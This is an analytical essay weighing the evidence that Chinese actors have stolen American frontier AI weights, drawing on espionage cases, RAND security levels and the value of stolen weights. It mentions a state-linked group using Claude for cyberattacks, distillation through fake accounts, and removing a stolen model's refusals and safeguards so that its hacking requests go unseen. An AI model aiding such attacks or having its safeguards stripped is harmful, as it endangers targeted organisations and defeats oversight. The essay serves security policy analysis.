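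Hackers working for a government can also use a frontier model without stealing it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked with high confidence to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, and had broken into a few. The group used Claude through accounts, as other customers do, and the campaign ended because Anthropic noticed it. With stolen weights, the group could have run the model without that risk.

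### What the larger numbers add

Warnings about Chinese espionage often cite much larger numbers than these few cases. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* counted 38% more activity by China-linked hackers in 2025 than in 2024, with the largest increase, 85%, in logistics. The figures cover every industry CrowdStrike monitors and don't count attempts on AI labs or thefts of weights. CrowdStrike also sells protection against such hackers, though that doesn't make the figures wrong.

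In February 2025 the Republican majority on the House Homeland Security Committee listed more than 60 espionage cases linked to the Chinese Communist Party over four years. The list covers trade-secret theft, leaks of military information and the harassment of dissidents. Bill Hannas of Georgetown University, a former CIA expert, told GZERO Media that known cases of outright theft benefiting China "number in the hundreds". He counts tens of thousands of cases of American technology reaching China, evidently including many that did not involve theft.

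These totals show that people regularly steal technology for Chinese companies and sometimes for the Chinese state, so it would be surprising if nobody in China wanted a frontier model. Mahmood's and Aschenbrenner's warnings about theft are reasonable inferences from China's record in other industries. But thefts in aviation or chemicals are weak evidence that anyone has got past the defenses around a particular model's weights.

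American courts have seen much stronger evidence of state involvement in trade-secret cases from other industries than in any AI case. In 2021 a jury in Cincinnati convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of trying to steal jet-engine technology from GE Aviation. Belgium had arrested Xu and extradited him to the United States, so prosecutors could try him in person and show the jury his messages to his targets.

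Such proof is rare even when prosecutors have years to find it. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned company accused of obtaining DuPont's method for making a white pigment. Prosecutors had already won a 15-year sentence against Walter Liew, the American businessman who sold Pangang the secrets. According to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, criminal court is often the hardest place to get a result in such cases, and the government can use trade measures and sanctions instead.

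### Denials and counter-accusations from Beijing

China's government denies the accusations, usually without discussing the details. When American officials threatened sanctions in July 2026 over the alleged "theft of U.S. intellectual property", China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, said Washington was stigmatizing Chinese companies on "various fabricated grounds". Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* quotes a spokesperson who called the American behavior a typical form of "AI hegemony". The American accusations were about distillation, so the denial didn't address hacking or the theft of weights.

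After the October sanctions over Ding's files, the ministry said the move "severely harms the legitimate rights and interests" of Chinese businesses (Tang 2026, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*). A denial like this is weak evidence, since a government would issue it whether or not it had stolen anything. The August ruling supports the Chinese side better, because an American judge examined the evidence of a government link and found it insufficient.

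China also accuses the United States of hacking its technology companies. In December 2024, China's national cyber emergency center said that American intelligence had stolen trade secrets from an advanced materials research institute and a company working on energy and digital technology. When a wave of cyberattacks hit DeepSeek's service in January 2025, Chinese state media reported that the traffic came from American internet addresses. But attackers anywhere can route traffic through such addresses, and these attacks disrupted the service rather than stealing anything.

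The best-documented American case became public in 2014, when Der Spiegel and the New York Times reported, from files leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had entered Huawei's servers and obtained source code for some of its products. American officials say that the US spies for national security and doesn't pass secrets to American companies. The case still shows that a capable state can take valuable code from a large technology company without the public learning of it for years.

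In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, because they worried that travelers might reveal confidential information or that Washington might detain them as a bargaining chip. The Information reported the same month that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. American spies have less reason to steal a Chinese model that anyone can download, but employees of Chinese labs know about unpublished methods and future plans. If more of these labs keep their best models closed, the weights will become a more attractive target too.

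### How much silence can show

A theft of weights could have happened without becoming public. The victim might not have noticed. Ding copied files for about a year, and Google seems to have found out only months after he had finished. The Wire China reports that Google then told the FBI within days. A company that did notice a theft might have kept quiet, as OpenAI did in 2023, and a government might have kept it secret to protect its sources.

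The weight to give this silence depends on how likely a theft would be to stay secret. If p is the probability of a theft before looking at the public record, and s is the probability that a theft would have stayed secret so far, then

probability of a theft, given silence = p × s ÷ (p × s + 1 − p)

Suppose someone starts with a 30% probability that a state has stolen a frontier model. If 80% of such thefts would stay secret, the absence of public reports lowers the probability only to 26%. If only 20% would stay secret, it falls to 8%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows what share of thefts would stay secret. For operations by a good intelligence service the share is probably high, so the absence of reports should reassure people only a little. But it isn't evidence of a theft either, because there would also be no reports if no theft had happened.

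Chinese labs' behavior gives better evidence. If Alibaba had the weights of Claude, it would have little reason to send Anthropic 151 million requests through fake accounts. It could run the model itself and see the exact probabilities and hidden reasoning that distillers can't buy. If Z.ai had the weights of Claude Fable 5, it wouldn't have had to give up on collecting hacking solutions from the model, because it could have switched off the outer safeguards. The campaigns therefore suggest that the labs behind them didn't have the weights of the models they were querying, at least at the time. They don't show whether a Chinese intelligence agency has weights that it hasn't shared.

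Open Chinese models can also be checked directly for stolen weights, because a model built from another model's weights usually keeps statistical traces of them, even after more training. In July 2025 an anonymous group compared Huawei's Pangu Pro with a version of Alibaba's Qwen and reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain patterns in their weights. The group took this as evidence of copying, which Huawei denied. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can make the same comparison between their own closed models and any Chinese weights they download. None of them has announced a match, although they have published many other accusations. This makes it unlikely that the leading open Chinese models are stolen American ones with some extra training.

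### How well the labs can defend themselves

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) is the usual reference on protecting weights. It divides attackers into five classes by their skill, time and money, and defines a security level for each. A lab at a given level can probably stop most operations by that class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
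| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for opportunities | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

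Besides having more money, attackers in the top two classes can use a state's legal powers and communications networks, and those in the top class may have tools years ahead of anything publicly known. RAND recommends keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, and planning for disloyal employees. It judged in 2024 that no lab could yet reach level 5, and that getting there would probably take help from national security agencies.

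Labs' public commitments mostly concern the middle levels of RAND's scale. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025 for the release of Claude Opus 4, it said the new measures were meant to stop criminal groups and most other attackers but not the most sophisticated state operations, which corresponds to about level 3. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommended level 2 for models with dangerous cyber abilities and level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted which employees could see its most important projects and isolated some systems from the internet. No leading lab has announced that it can stop a top-priority operation by a major state.

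The size of the weights helps defenders. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its models. Kimi K3's file is 1.56 terabytes, so copying it at one megabyte a second would take 18 days, giving the lab time to notice. Ding's 14,000 pages would fit on an ordinary memory stick, and an engineer can simply remember an important training method. Labs can therefore guard their weights more easily than their methods, which may be one reason why the known thefts involve documents and messages.

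### What stolen weights would be worth

A thief could use a stolen model at once, and one copy wouldn't need many chips. A model the size of Kimi K3 fits in the memory of 12 Nvidia H200s, with a little left over for running it. American labs don't publish the sizes of their best models, but even one five times as large would fit on about 60. China had the equivalent of roughly two million H100s at the end of 2025, so it could easily run enough copies for an intelligence agency or a research team. Serving hundreds of millions of people would be harder, because Chinese labs are already short of chips for their own customers.

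The thief could also train the model further, for example to remove its refusals or improve its Chinese, or use its exact output probabilities to train a smaller model that runs well on Huawei's chips, for which the original wasn't designed. A government might find the stolen model most valuable for secret work such as hacking, because American companies couldn't see its requests or block them.

Like a downloaded open model, stolen weights come without the training data and know-how used to make them, so the thief could improve the model but would struggle to build the next one. Suppose a lab that is six months behind steals an American lab's model on the day it is finished, and so catches up. If the thief learns nothing else from the theft, it will be behind again six months later, because by then it would have built an equally good model itself and the American lab will have a better one,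 so it would have to steal every new model to keep up.

The theft would be worth more if the model helped with research. Parrack assumes that both labs have equally capable models when estimating how much a shortage of compute slows research. A lab with a weaker model would be slower still. Stealing the better model would remove that extra handicap, but not the shortage of compute. As AI models do more of the work of building their successors, the benefit from each theft should grow, and so should a government's incentive to attempt one.

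A company would find stolen weights harder to use than a government would. The company couldn't publish them, because the American lab could recognize its own model, and even selling access would be risky if the model answered like the original. A successful theft might therefore never show up in public measurements of the lag. Chinese labs would still seem to be months behind while a government agency had a model as good as the best American one.
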